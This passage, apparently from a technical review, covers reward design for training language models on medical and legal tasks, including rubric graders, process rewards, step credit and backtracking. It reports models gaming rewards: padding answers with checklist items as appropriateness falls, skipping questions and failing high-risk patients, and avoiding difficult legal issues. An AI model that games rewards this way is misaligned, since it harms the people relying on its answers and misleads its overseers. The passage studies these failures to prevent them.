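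Results on HealthBench, which involved neither grader, confirmed the damage. The medical model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end of training, when it reached 0.316.

The 53,447 wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36%, the grader accepted part of a compound requirement, such as a warning sign without the instruction to call an ambulance.
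- In 35%, it treated something the answer had only implied, or left out, as if the answer had stated it.
- In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the precise claim.

The strong grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same. A better grader therefore helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, and it costs more to run.

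Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to tell when to stop training. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how probable those answers are under the policy with and without the rubric. The difference, averaged over tokens, approaches zero as the policy learns to answer as though it had seen the rubric. This measure tracked the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the scores' own peak. The weak grader's reward kept rising until the end of training or close to it, so it could not be used to decide when to stop. The measure needs no outside grader, but it can only limit the damage from training on a weak grader's rewards.

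*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) examines cases in which a grader gives credit for content that the answer leaves out entirely. In one case, a patient with a new stent asks how often to have check-ups and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer states only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

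To measure how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the two graders gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Some of the credit after the first kind of deletion may be due to incomplete edits, since a model made them, but removing the required content should still have reduced credit far more than it did.

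One such mistake can reverse what the policy learns. If the four replies about the baby form a GRPO group, the average reward is 0.70 and reply B, at 0.67, becomes slightly less probable. Suppose B mentions that some fevers need urgent care without telling the mother to seek it, and the grader gives credit anyway. B's reward rises to 1.00 and the average to 0.78, so training reinforces B more than any other reply.

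In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the grader gives three scores per criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports that content. Only the lowest score counts. A small reader model also answers factual questions using only the policy's answer, as a check that doesn't depend on the grader. Between training stages, the method rewrites ambiguous criteria and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy keeps failing.

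Qwen3-4B's accuracy score on HealthBench's hardest questions rose from 8.83 to 10.56 with ordinary GRPO and to 13.02 with the full method. However, Dr. GRPO, which changes the training algorithm and has no evidence checks, reached 13.28. For Qwen3-8B, the full method scored higher than Dr. GRPO, 10.34 to 9.72. Removing the evidence checks lowered the smaller model's score by 1.22 points, while freezing the criteria and weights lowered it by 3.17, so most of the benefit seems to come from revising the rubric. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once, and differences of this size could easily be chance.

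### When a better score means a worse answer

Even a perfect grader can only apply the rubric it is given. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader with answers from the starting model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

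Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation is that rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by including something, and only 8.6% went to criteria about being correct or leaving something out. An expert can list the facts a good answer needs, but not all the ways an answer might mislead. The explanation is plausible, though they say their evidence is correlational. They suggest adding more negative criteria and changing the weights, but they don't test either change.

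*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts much of the blame on the addition. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, then scored it on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the score on the criteria specific to each conversation, the kind the training rewarded. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of consensus criteria from physicians, which ask whether the answer gets the decision right for this patient. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. To the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which asks that the referral not be buried in text. (A language model, not a clinician, did the scoring.)

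The incentive to name checklist items was visible before any training. The researchers edited the starting model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of clinical work. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. In the fever example, urgent care and the absence of ibuprofen could form one group worth 9 points, and warning signs and feeding advice another worth 6. Replies A and D would then earn 0.60, and B and C 0.40, so the replies that are safe to follow would score higher. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care",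 that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains.

| Training reward for Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
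| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so adding up the criteria was part of the problem. Shorter answers and different weights made almost no difference. Most of the loss remained under all of these rewards, so Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could still account for much of it. The two explanations also overlap, since a failure clause both adds a negative criterion and changes how the criteria are added up. A single overall score did as well as ProRubric in medicine but not in science, where ProRubric recovered 7.5 points and the simpler changes recovered at most 3.2.

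Stricter grouping has a drawback under GRPO because it erases differences in reward between answers. Replies A and D now tie, although D is better. When the researchers put all the criteria into one group, all eight attempts received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets, so those sets provided no training signal.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tests supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning, on example answers published with RubricHub. For answering patients' messages, this worked better than any of the rubric rewards. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's appropriateness to 66.3, well above the starting model. The fine-tuned model's overall HealthBench score was 35.1, against 34.7 for ProRubric, but it lost 5.7 points on a medical exam, where ProRubric lost almost nothing.

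## Rewarding the steps as well as the outcome

Answer keys and rubrics usually produce one score for a whole attempt, so the credit assignment problem remains because the score doesn't show which step earned it. Suppose an agent handling the lisinopril request opens the medication list three times, looks for a recent potassium test and correctly passes the request to a doctor. Basic GRPO reinforces the two pointless look-ups as strongly as the search for the test. If the agent makes the same search in another attempt but then renews the prescription anyway, training makes the search less likely.

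Over enough attempts these mistakes partly cancel out, because a useful search appears more often in successes than in failures. But each extra step adds noise, and attempting a long task thousands of times takes a lot of compute. Some researchers therefore combine the outcome reward for the final result with process rewards for intermediate steps of reasoning or action.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on outcomes, using school maths problems. Both led to about as many right answers, but outcome feedback alone left more faulty working behind those answers. A year later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to harder problems. A grading model trained on those labels picked correct solutions out of many attempts more reliably than one trained on final answers. They used the grading model only to choose between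 solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. DeepSeek-R1 then did very well in maths without step labels, which made the labelling look like a lot of work for little benefit. It is less clear that outcome rewards are enough when an agent has to gather the facts itself.

### An agent that pays for its questions

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz test this with three simulators in which an agent either asks for a finding or commits to an action. In the diagnostics simulator, an adult arrives with chest or abdominal pain. A program has already drawn the true severity (none, moderate or high) and 18 yes-or-no findings, and the agent starts without any that bear on the decision. It may request one finding per turn. When it commits to one of five actions, the episode ends and the reward is

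R = U − 0.03 × number of questions

where U is the value of that action for a patient of that severity, taken from a table that Murphy and Saenz wrote by hand.

Because they set all the probabilities, they could calculate the best possible policy, called the oracle. Before each question, the oracle calculates how every possible answer would change the best action. It stops asking and chooses an action once no question is expected to add more to the reward than its penalty takes away. In one chest pain case, its four questions confirm a raised troponin (a sign of heart damage), an abnormal ECG, severe breathlessness and low blood pressure, and it then chooses emergency treatment. The action earns 0.95 and the questions subtract 0.12, so the reward is 0.83. On average, the oracle asks 3.9 questions per case.

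Murphy and Saenz trained MedGemma, a 4-billion-parameter medical model from Google, on 300 generated cases per task. They then had each trained policy attempt 60 new cases twelve times. The table gives the average R, excluding any extra training rewards. The diagnostics results after training are averages of three runs, and the others come from single runs.

| Task and training | Average value | Value in high-risk cases | Questions per case |
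|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostics, before training | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Diagnostics, outcome reward | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Diagnostics, outcome reward and step credit | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| Refills, before training | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| Refills, worked examples | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Refills, examples, then outcome reward | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Refills, examples, then both rewards | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

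In diagnostics, the outcome reward raised the average value by 0.034 while the policy asked about 0.7 fewer questions per case. Asking fewer questions accounted for about 0.02 of that gain, or roughly three-fifths, so most of the improvement did not come from better actions. In one high-risk abdominal case, the policy most often asked a single question and admitted the patient, for a reward of 0.17, whereas the oracle asked four questions and chose emergency treatment.

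The oracle maximises the same R and asks twice as many questions, so R is not a bad reward, but it is hard to learn from. Each question lowers R by 0.03, while its benefit appears only if the model uses the answer well, which a small model often fails to do. Dropping the question is therefore easier to learn than using the answer well. Admitting the patient is also a tolerable choice in most cases, so failing the rare emergency barely lowers the average. Using a larger model or training for longer might produce the better policy, but the experiments don't test this.

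The refill results show the same problem after supervised fine-tuning. The model first learned from 800 worked examples of gathering evidence before deciding. It then asked too many questions about low-risk patients, which lowered its average value, but it handled high-risk patients better. Reinforcement learning then raised the average from 0.318 to 0.431 but cut the value in high-risk cases from 0.195 to 0.032, well below the untrained model's. Only seven of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so this loss reduced the overall average by about 0.02, and gains on the other 53 easily outweighed it.

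Murphy and Saenz also report a common measure that would not have shown the damage. It is the share of cases in which at least one of the twelve attempts came within 0.03 of the oracle's reward, which they call support. In high-risk refill cases it stayed at 100% throughout. A policy that succeeds in only one attempt out of five will still succeed at least once in twelve attempts 93% of the time, even though it would fail most patients, who each get one attempt.

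### Paying for lower uncertainty

The step credit in the table rewards questions that reduce uncertainty about the patient's condition. After each answer, a program updates the probabilities of the hidden states and calculates their entropy,

H = −Σ p × ln p

which is zero when one state is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The unit is the nat. The training reward becomes

R_train = U − 0.03 × number of questions + λ × total fall in entropy

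where λ is the weight on information. Take an invented patient with a 60% chance of being at no risk, a 30% chance of moderate risk and a 10% chance of high risk. The entropy is 0.90 nats. If a reassuring answer changes the chances to 82%, 14% and 4%, the entropy falls to 0.57, so the question has removed 0.33 nats.

A useful question also removes about the same amount in the third simulator, where the agent chooses the intensity of a blood-thinning treatment without knowing the patient's risks of clotting and bleeding. The agent gains 0.33λ for such a question and loses 0.03 for asking it, so it breaks even when the weight λ is 0.03/0.33, or about 0.09. Murphy and Saenz tried weights above and below that value.

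| λ | Net pay for removing 0.33 nats | Questions per case | Attempts that stop after one question | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.030 | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | −0.020 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | +0.003 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | +0.036 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 |

The number of questions changed much as the arithmetic predicts. At λ = 0.1, which Murphy and Saenz call the most calibrated setting, the average came close to the oracle's 2.77. That average is misleading, though, because if 62% of attempts stopped after one question, the rest must have averaged more than five. The policy had therefore not learned to ask roughly three questions when three were needed. The policy's average value was also lower than with no step credit. Murphy and Saenz point out that even the oracle beats the best fixed treatment by only 0.075 in this task, which leaves little to gain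 from better questions.

The overshoot at λ = 0.2 occurs because the credits in a dialogue add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy, so an agent that ends with less uncertainty receives more credit. With a large λ, the agent gets more reward if it keeps asking after the decision is settled. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed that adding rewards of roughly this form leaves the best policy unchanged, provided that the last state of every episode counts the same, which it doesn't here. Murphy and Saenz acknowledge that their credit can change which procedure is best.

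Rewarding lower uncertainty can also penalize questions that a doctor would find useful. If the invented patient's first answer is alarming, the chances might change to 30%, 35% and 35%. The entropy then rises to 1.10 nats, and the question gets negative credit even though it uncovered a possible emergency. Later answers may make up for this, but a policy that commits right after the first answer gets a lower training reward than if it hadn't asked. Murphy and Saenz suggest that future rewards could measure how much a question improves the decision.

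Even this imperfect credit helped in diagnostics, with λ at 0.2. The average value reached 0.313, compared with 0.285 for the outcome reward, although the ranges of the three runs overlapped. The better evidence comes from the 35 moderate cases, where support rose from 38% to 67%. There were only two high-risk cases. The untrained model could solve one of them, but one of the three outcome-only runs lost that ability, which lowered average support from 0.50 to 0.33. All three runs with step credit could still solve it, but one simulated abdominal case is too little evidence for a safety claim.

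For refills, step credit only delayed the decline. At an early checkpoint, the value in high-risk cases was 0.205 with step credit and −0.007 without it, but by the end of training it was close to zero for both policies.

Murphy and Saenz also tried separating the two skills into phases. In one phase the model could only gather findings, and in the other it could only choose an action based on them. In diagnostics, support in high-risk cases reached 100% at the best checkpoint, which they had picked using the test cases themselves. At that checkpoint, support in harmless cases had dropped from 48% to 4% because the model kept investigating. By the end of training, support in high-risk cases was back at 50%, and the model was asking five questions per case.

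A further experiment started from a model whose worked examples contained few emergencies. At the start, the model chose emergency treatment in 21% of its attempts, which gave training something to reinforce, and it could solve all 14 high-risk test cases at least once in twelve attempts. After training with step credit, it could solve only two of the 14, although its average value in those cases rose from −0.285 to 0.092. It had learned to avoid the worst results without learning the right procedure. When the examples contained no emergencies, the model never chose emergency treatment, so training had nothing to reinforce.

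All these results come from one small model and invented patients whose answers are always accurate, and clinical experts have not validated the table of values. They are good evidence that a higher average reward can hide a worse procedure, but they give little indication of how often this happens with larger models and real records.

### Giving each action its own credit

The simulators add the step credits to the reward for the whole dialogue, so training still reinforces a pointless question in an otherwise informative dialogue, as in the lisinopril example. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns the credit for each action to the tokens the model wrote for that action.

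Rewarding steps is meant to help when every attempt in a group fails. In samples from a 1.5-billion-parameter model early in training, 96.5% of attempts failed, and 85.6% of groups had no successful attempt to learn from. Yet human annotators and a strong language model judged that 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts contained something informative, such as a valid operation or progress towards the goal.

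Before training, a language model writes a list of items for each type of task. Evidence items cover relevant facts an action may reveal, execution items cover parts of the task it may complete, and invalidity items cover actions the environment cannot carry out. Software checks each action and its result against the list, without calling a judge model during training. The reward for step *t* is

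rₜ = (1 − λ) × Fₜ + λ × Bₜ

where λ is again a weight, though a different one from before. Fₜ adds up the evidence and execution items that the action satisfies and subtracts points for invalid actions. Bₜ counts only evidence and execution items that no earlier action had satisfied.

Suppose the list for the limitation defence has four evidence items worth 0.25 each, one of which is reading the contract. With λ at 0.5, the first reading earns 0.25. A second reading earns 0.125, because it still counts in F but not in B. An agent could therefore still collect points by opening the same file again and again. Zhang and colleagues normalise these rewards across steps that start from similar situations, then combine them with the usual comparison of whole attempts. When every attempt fails, that comparison contributes nothing, so the agent learns only from the step rewards.

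The method improved the score on a simulated shopping site by 6.0% to 12.6% over competing methods with a 7-billion-parameter model. On questions that require a search engine, the gain with a 3-billion-parameter model was 1.9% to 18.3%. In simulated household tasks, however, the 1.5-billion-parameter version succeeded in 92.5% of the cleaning tasks, while a method that reassesses steps after seeing how the attempt ended reached 97.6%.

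These environments are simpler than a law firm's files, where the important document differs from case to case. Still, some items would suit a whole class of professional tasks. An agent reviewing any refill could earn credit for looking up the latest blood test, and one assessing any limitation defence could earn credit for searching the correspondence for an acknowledgement of the debt. Software could confirm either action from the log without judging any prose.

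### Court judgments as a key to the argument

Reasoning leaves no such log of actions, so a reward for written steps must compare them with something else. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) uses court judgments. Its dataset, LEGIT, contains 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments converted into trees. The root of each tree is the claimant's demand, and each branch contains an argument that the demand depends on, along with the court's conclusion.

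One case concerns a family's claim on an accident insurance policy after a man's death. The insurer must pay only if the accident was sudden, fortuitous and external. Whether it was external depends on whether he choked or died of an existing illness. A model that correctly predicts the court's order without considering these conditions is little help to a lawyer.

Lee and colleagues removed cases involving damages or shares of fault, where the judge has discretion, so the recorded order is a fairer reference than a criminal sentence would be. For a tree with N issues below the root, the score is

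5 × (order correct) + (2/N) × (issues covered) + (3/N) × (issues covered and decided correctly)

with a maximum of 10. The median case has seven issues. An answer with the right order that covers five of them and decides four correctly would score 5 + 1.43 + 1.71, or about 8.1.

Two groups of Korean lawyers applied these criteria to answers on 44 cases and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance). The strongest language models agreed less closely with the lawyers, at 0.62 to 0.74, and tended to give credit for legal concepts that were similar but not the same.

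The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, with this score as the GRPO reward. They used different models as graders in training and testing, which reduces the risk that the score rose only because Gemma had learned the training grader's quirks. The average score rose from 4.02 to 4.77, close to the 4.82 of a model nearly seven times as large that hadn't had this training. Half the points are for the final order, so the score doesn't measure reasoning alone.

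The policy rewarded only for the final order scored 4.31. It also got fewer orders right than the policy trained on the full score, although the order was all it had been rewarded for. Lee and colleagues conclude that rewarding the quality of the reasoning leads to better outcomes in law, in contrast to the recipe that worked for maths. A likely reason is that when all eight attempts at a case get the order wrong, an order-only reward gives them all the same score, while the tree still gives more points to the attempts with better arguments. However, they ran each kind of training only once, and a difference between two runs of a small model can't show whether the conclusion holds in general.

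The trained model also covered fewer issues than before, even though the score never deducts points for raising an issue and getting it wrong. In a case with seven issues, even a wrongly decided issue earns 2/7, or 0.29 points. But the right order is worth 5 points, so if discussing a difficult issue lowers the chance of getting the order right by more than about six percentage points, the model scores higher on average by leaving the issue out. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that the policy learned to keep to straightforward issues. A lawyer would often prefer the model to discuss the difficult ones, since even a flawed discussion shows that the issue exists.

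Giving the untrained model relevant statutes and precedents improved coverage as well as correctness and raised the score by about 0.4. This suggests that the model had been missing some issues because it lacked legal knowledge.

### Chains of medical evidence

Published medical cases are rarely as orderly as a court judgment, so *MedCEG* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) built its reference from a stronger model's explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro explained the answers to about 10,000 difficult questions, and the researchers kept only explanations that reached the known answer. Three other models broke each explanation into links such as "biopsy confirms carcinoma", and the researchers kept the links that at least two of these models had extracted. Software then traced the links backwards from the conclusion and removed shortcuts, such as a direct link from A to C when A already led to B and B led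 to C.

During training, a model extracts the links from the policy's reasoning, and three scores compare them with the reference. Node coverage measures how closely the policy's medical concepts match those in the reference. Structural correctness is the share of reference links that the policy reproduced. Chain completeness is the share that belong to the largest connected piece.

Take an invented reference with five links:

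diabetes → nerve damage → unnoticed injury → ulcer → infected ulcer → bone infection

If the policy reproduces every link except the one from the injury to the ulcer, structural correctness is 4/5. Completeness is only 2/5, because the gap splits the chain into two pieces of two links each. If the missing link is the first one, both scores are 4/5. The policy therefore loses more for a gap in the middle than for a missing first link.

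All three scores measure how much of the reference appears in the reasoning, and none penalizes added false statements. The policy could reproduce the whole chain, add that the ulcer proves the patient has gout, and lose nothing unless the mistake also changed its answer. The same imbalance made rubric-trained models write longer and worse answers. The reference also contains only one route to the diagnosis, so a doctor who reached it by a different but sound argument would score badly.

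Mu and colleagues combined these scores with rewards for a correct answer and the right format. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on part of their examples, then ran reinforcement learning on the rest. The second stage raised accuracy from 71.96% to 75.41% on MedQA, a set of exam questions, and from 28.65% to 31.55% on open diagnostic cases. A separate version trained only with supervised fine-tuning reached 73.06% and 28.09%. Training with only the answer and format rewards brought marginal gains. Rewarding more steps isn't always better, since performance was much worse when the reference included all the extracted links instead of just the chains leading to the conclusion.

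To assess the reasoning itself, the researchers sampled 2,000 correctly answered questions per model and had three language models grade the explanations. MedCEG got an overall score of 8.64 and the next-best model 7.89. AlphaMed, a model trained only on outcomes, matched MedCEG's accuracy on MedQA but scored just 0.98 for logical coherence. Human experts' scores were within half a point of the automatic ones 73.6% of the time.

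Comparing only correct answers is a sensible way to test whether good reasoning accompanies good results, but it leaves out the most important case for safety, where a model argues persuasively for a wrong diagnosis. If the training made all of the model's explanations more coherent, its mistakes may also have become harder to spot.

A checker that looks up facts could help catch false statements. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* trains a verifier, Med-TIV, that can search medical sources several times before it gives a verdict. The training needs labels only for whole chains of thought, not for separate steps. Before each round of training, the researchers drop examples on which all eight of the verifier's attempts earn the same reward.

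A 7-billion-parameter model answers each question up to 32 times, and a vote weighted by verdicts from the verifier, Med-TIV, decides the final answer. Accuracy rose by 23.5% on MedQA and by 32.0% on a harder set of questions, relative to the model's own accuracy, not in percentage points. The method also needed about an eighth as many sampled answers as earlier verifiers to reach the same accuracy. These results don't show that Med-TIV would work as a training reward, because the model that wrote the answers was never trained against it and so had no chance to learn which errors the verifier misses.

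### Does a better-looking trace mean better reasoning?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still doubt that process rewards improve reasoning, because graders score the text and training therefore teaches the model to write text that scores well. Suppose a process reward gives credit for mentioning age, weight and creatinine. The model that halved the apixaban dose for anyone over 80 can learn to mention all three and still decide by age. Its reasoning would look more careful than before, but it would list the 82-year-old man's details correctly and still recommend too low a dose.

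The rewards in these experiments require more than careful-looking prose. Murphy and Saenz's agent earns credit for information it has actually obtained. A model trained on LEGIT has to reach the court's conclusion on each issue to earn full marks, which is much harder to fake than mentioning the issue. In both LEGIT and MedCEG, training on the reasoning also improved the final answers more than training on the answers alone. That improvement would be hard to explain if the models had learned only to make their answers look well reasoned.

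This reply is a fairly strong defence of process rewards as a training method, but it doesn't show that the model uses its written reasoning to reach the answer. The extra feedback could have taught the model more law or medicine, which would improve the reasoning and the answer separately. To find out, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too, as later sections describe.

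In the apixaban case, developers can at least include enough patients over 80 who need the full dose that the outcome reward penalises deciding by age alone. The process reward still requires the model to consider weight and kidney function. But developers have to suspect the shortcut before they know to add these patients.

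## Dead ends in reasoning and how a model gets out of them

A process reward can be used to check that each step is sound, but a chain of sound steps may still fail to reach a solution. The model then has to recognize that its approach won't work, return to a step where another approach is possible, and try that one.

A dead end is a state from which the model cannot complete the task without undoing or abandoning an earlier step. In an invented example, a shop in England delivers a laptop to a customer on 1 March. It stops working, and on 5 April she asks for her money back. A model has to find a remedy that she can claim, and it writes:

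1. The engineer's report shows that the laptop was already faulty when it arrived.
2. The customer therefore has a claim against the shop under the Consumer Rights Act 2015.
3. Try the short-term right to reject, which would give her a full refund.
4. That right lasts 30 days from delivery.
5. The laptop arrived on 1 March.
6. She rejected it on 5 April, 35 days later.

None of these lines is wrong, but the sixth rules out the approach. Miscounting the days would have been a slip, which the model could correct in the next sentence without changing its approach. Reading the whole Act to find the remedies would have been slow but viable, and the model should then carry on. Dead ends and slow paths are easy to confuse partway through, because in both cases the model has written a lot and still has no answer.

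### How far back to go

Backtracking means returning to an earlier step and continuing differently. In *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025) say where the model should return to under their proposed training method, the Diligent Learner. It should keep the longest prefix, or opening part, of its chain that can still lead to a correct solution. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, write this prefix as β(c), where c is the whole chain.

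For the laptop, β(c) is the first two lines. Going back one step removes only line 6, which leaves the model rechecking dates for a right that has already expired. Starting over throws away lines 1 and 2, so the model must work through the engineer's report again. Going back to line 2 lets it try repair or replacement, which the customer can still demand.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of proving that no positive integers without common factors satisfy a² + b² = 6c². The first attempt compares the sizes of the numbers and gets stuck when c is the smallest, so the search returns to the start. The next idea is to find a number k such that the two sides leave different remainders when divided by k. Choosing k = 2 gives no contradiction, because a and b could both be odd, so the search returns only to the choice of k. The proof works with k = 3. A square leaves a remainder of 0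 or 1 when divided by 3, and a and b are not both divisible by 3, so the left side leaves 1 or 2 while the right side leaves 0.

Someone had to work through k = 2 to find that it fails, but a textbook would print only the argument for k = 3. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that written solutions rarely include false starts, so a model trained on them has few examples of backtracking to learn from.

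Their theory also requires that the model's chance of producing a correct next step never falls below some fixed level. Suppose that chance is 50% and the solution takes ten steps. A model that never goes back gets all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. If it learned of every mistake immediately and retried from the last correct step, it would need about 20 steps on average. The search takes longer when the model discovers mistakes later, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that, under their assumptions, the amount of search no longer grows exponentially with the length of the solution.

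Assuming that the chance stays fixed may be optimistic. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"*, measured it on logic-circuit puzzles that get harder with each step. As the puzzles got deeper, the chance fell faster than linearly in small models but fell less in the leading models.

A more serious assumption for professional work is that there is a validator, a mechanism that reliably judges whether a chain of reasoning is valid and reaches a correct answer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. That is true of the proof above and of the 30 days. It is less clear for the finance director's letter in the limitation case, because the letter needs interpretation.

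### Training on failed branches

Beresnev and colleagues turned the criterion into a training method called Pyligent. The model writes one action at a time. It can add a step, give a final answer, or name an earlier step to return to and give a reason for going back.

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions, which teaches the model the format and gives it some chance of producing good steps. The model then tries several continuations from part of a known solution, and a checking program accepts or rejects them. The software stores all the branches as a tree. At first, the starting points are near the end of the solution, where little work remains, and later they move towards the beginning.

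Another round of fine-tuning uses this tree's successful branches as examples of what to write next and its failed branches as examples of where to return. If a branch goes wrong after step 1 and the checker rejects it at step 4, the training example contains all four steps, and the correct output is an instruction to return to step 1, with the checker's reason.

After a return, the software deletes the abandoned steps from the text. Deletion alone would put the model back in the same position where it made its mistake, and it could easily repeat the mistake. So the software inserts a short trace with the reason for the return, the first step of the abandoned branch and the step at which the branch failed. In the laptop case, the trace would record that the model had tried the short-term right to reject and that the 30 days had run out. The model learns only to continue after these traces,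 not to write them.

The clearest test uses a hidden graph, a network of positions in which the model sees only the moves available from its current position. The model has to get from the start to the goal without reaching a position marked as failure. A legal move may lead to a dead end that only becomes apparent several moves later. Beresnev and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on 300 of these graphs and tested it on 200. The figures are averages of three runs.

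| Training of Qwen3-0.6B | Graphs solved | Steps per graph | Backtracks per graph | Exact backtracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 29.9 | 0 | – |
| None, reasoning mode on | 0.2% | 14.7 | 0 | – |
| Successful paths only | 3.8% | 24.2 | 0.5 | 23.2% |
| Pyligent | 76.5% | 11.0 | 2.1 | 47.7% |

A backtrack is exact if it returns to the last step before the path went wrong, as the Diligent Learner criterion requires. If the model returns to an earlier sound step, it wastes some moves but can still reach the goal. Other inexact backtracks, such as leaving a path that was still good, are much more damaging. Only 11% of attempts with at least one of these more damaging backtracks succeeded.

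The 72.7-point lead over training on successful paths is strong evidence that this model had to see failed branches to learn the task. The gains were smaller on tasks where a solver can succeed without backing out. On small Sudoku puzzles of mixed difficulty, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 82% with Pyligent and 65% after training on successful paths. On the hardest puzzles, it solved 66% with Pyligent and 48% after training on successful paths. When each step also had to include an explanation in words, the scores on the mixed set fell to 58% with Pyligent and 31% with training on successful paths.

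In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, the figures were 50.4% and 29.4%. The paper's abstract gives this gain as 13 points, but the detailed results show 21. About a quarter of the tasks were solved only by the Pyligent model, and it backtracked in just over 11% of those successes, so most of the improvement there must have come from choosing better moves in the first place. Exploration gives the model both failures and extra correct steps to learn from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the failures.

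Beresnev and colleagues also tried spending three times as long on the failed branches in Sudoku. The backtracks improved, but the model usually solved fewer puzzles, which suggests that choosing where to return is a different skill from knowing what to do next.

Pyligent uses supervised fine-tuning throughout and depends on an exact checker. Failure is also obvious in the hidden graph, because the model either sees the forbidden position or has no further moves. The model has to keep track of the route and choose a return point, but it hardly has to detect errors. In the laptop case, it would have to work out for itself that "35 days" rules out the refund.

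### Correcting an answer without being told it is wrong

In 2023, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues, reported that language models tended to become less accurate when they reviewed and revised their own answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. Earlier experiments had looked more promising partly because researchers used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. GPT-4o had similar help when it wrote the training examples for HuatuoGPT-o1.

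A model that is usually right can lower its score by reviewing its answers, because it has more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to repair. Suppose it first answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, then repairs 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. It gains six correct answers and loses eight, so its score falls to 78, even though it is three times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 80% accuracy, it would have to be more than four times as likely for reviewing to raise its score.

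Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to train this ability directly in 2024, with a method called SCoRe. The model answers a problem, receives a general instruction to look for mistakes, and answers again. Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections had worked poorly, because the examples contained mistakes that the trained model no longer made and because the model could do well by giving its best answer first and repeating it.

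SCoRe uses reinforcement learning in two stages to prevent this. In the first stage, the reward depends on the second answer, while a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. The model therefore cannot improve its score just by answering better the first time. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards. The second answer also gets a bonus if it corrects a wrong first answer and a penalty if it replaces a right one with a wrong one, so training acts directly on the two rates in the example above.

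After this training, the model's second answers to maths and programming problems were more accurate than its first, even without outside feedback while answering. This shows that the weakness Huang and colleagues found in the models of 2023 was not permanent. But SCoRe always prompts the model to review a finished answer, whereas an agent in the middle of a case has to decide for itself when to review its work and which earlier steps to recheck.

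### What reinforcement learning changes at a dead end

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with a reward for the final answer, began to recheck its steps without being prompted to. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves that an outcome reward can teach a model to retreat from a dead end. The proof uses a toy setting in which the "model" is a table of probabilities for each move based on the previous one.

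Several branches lead away from a fork, and the target lies at the end of one of them. Each branch is a row of links, and each link is two junctions joined by several parallel connections. Fine-tuning on the shortest routes strengthens forward moves but leaves the probabilities of backward moves unchanged, because the shortest routes never go backwards.
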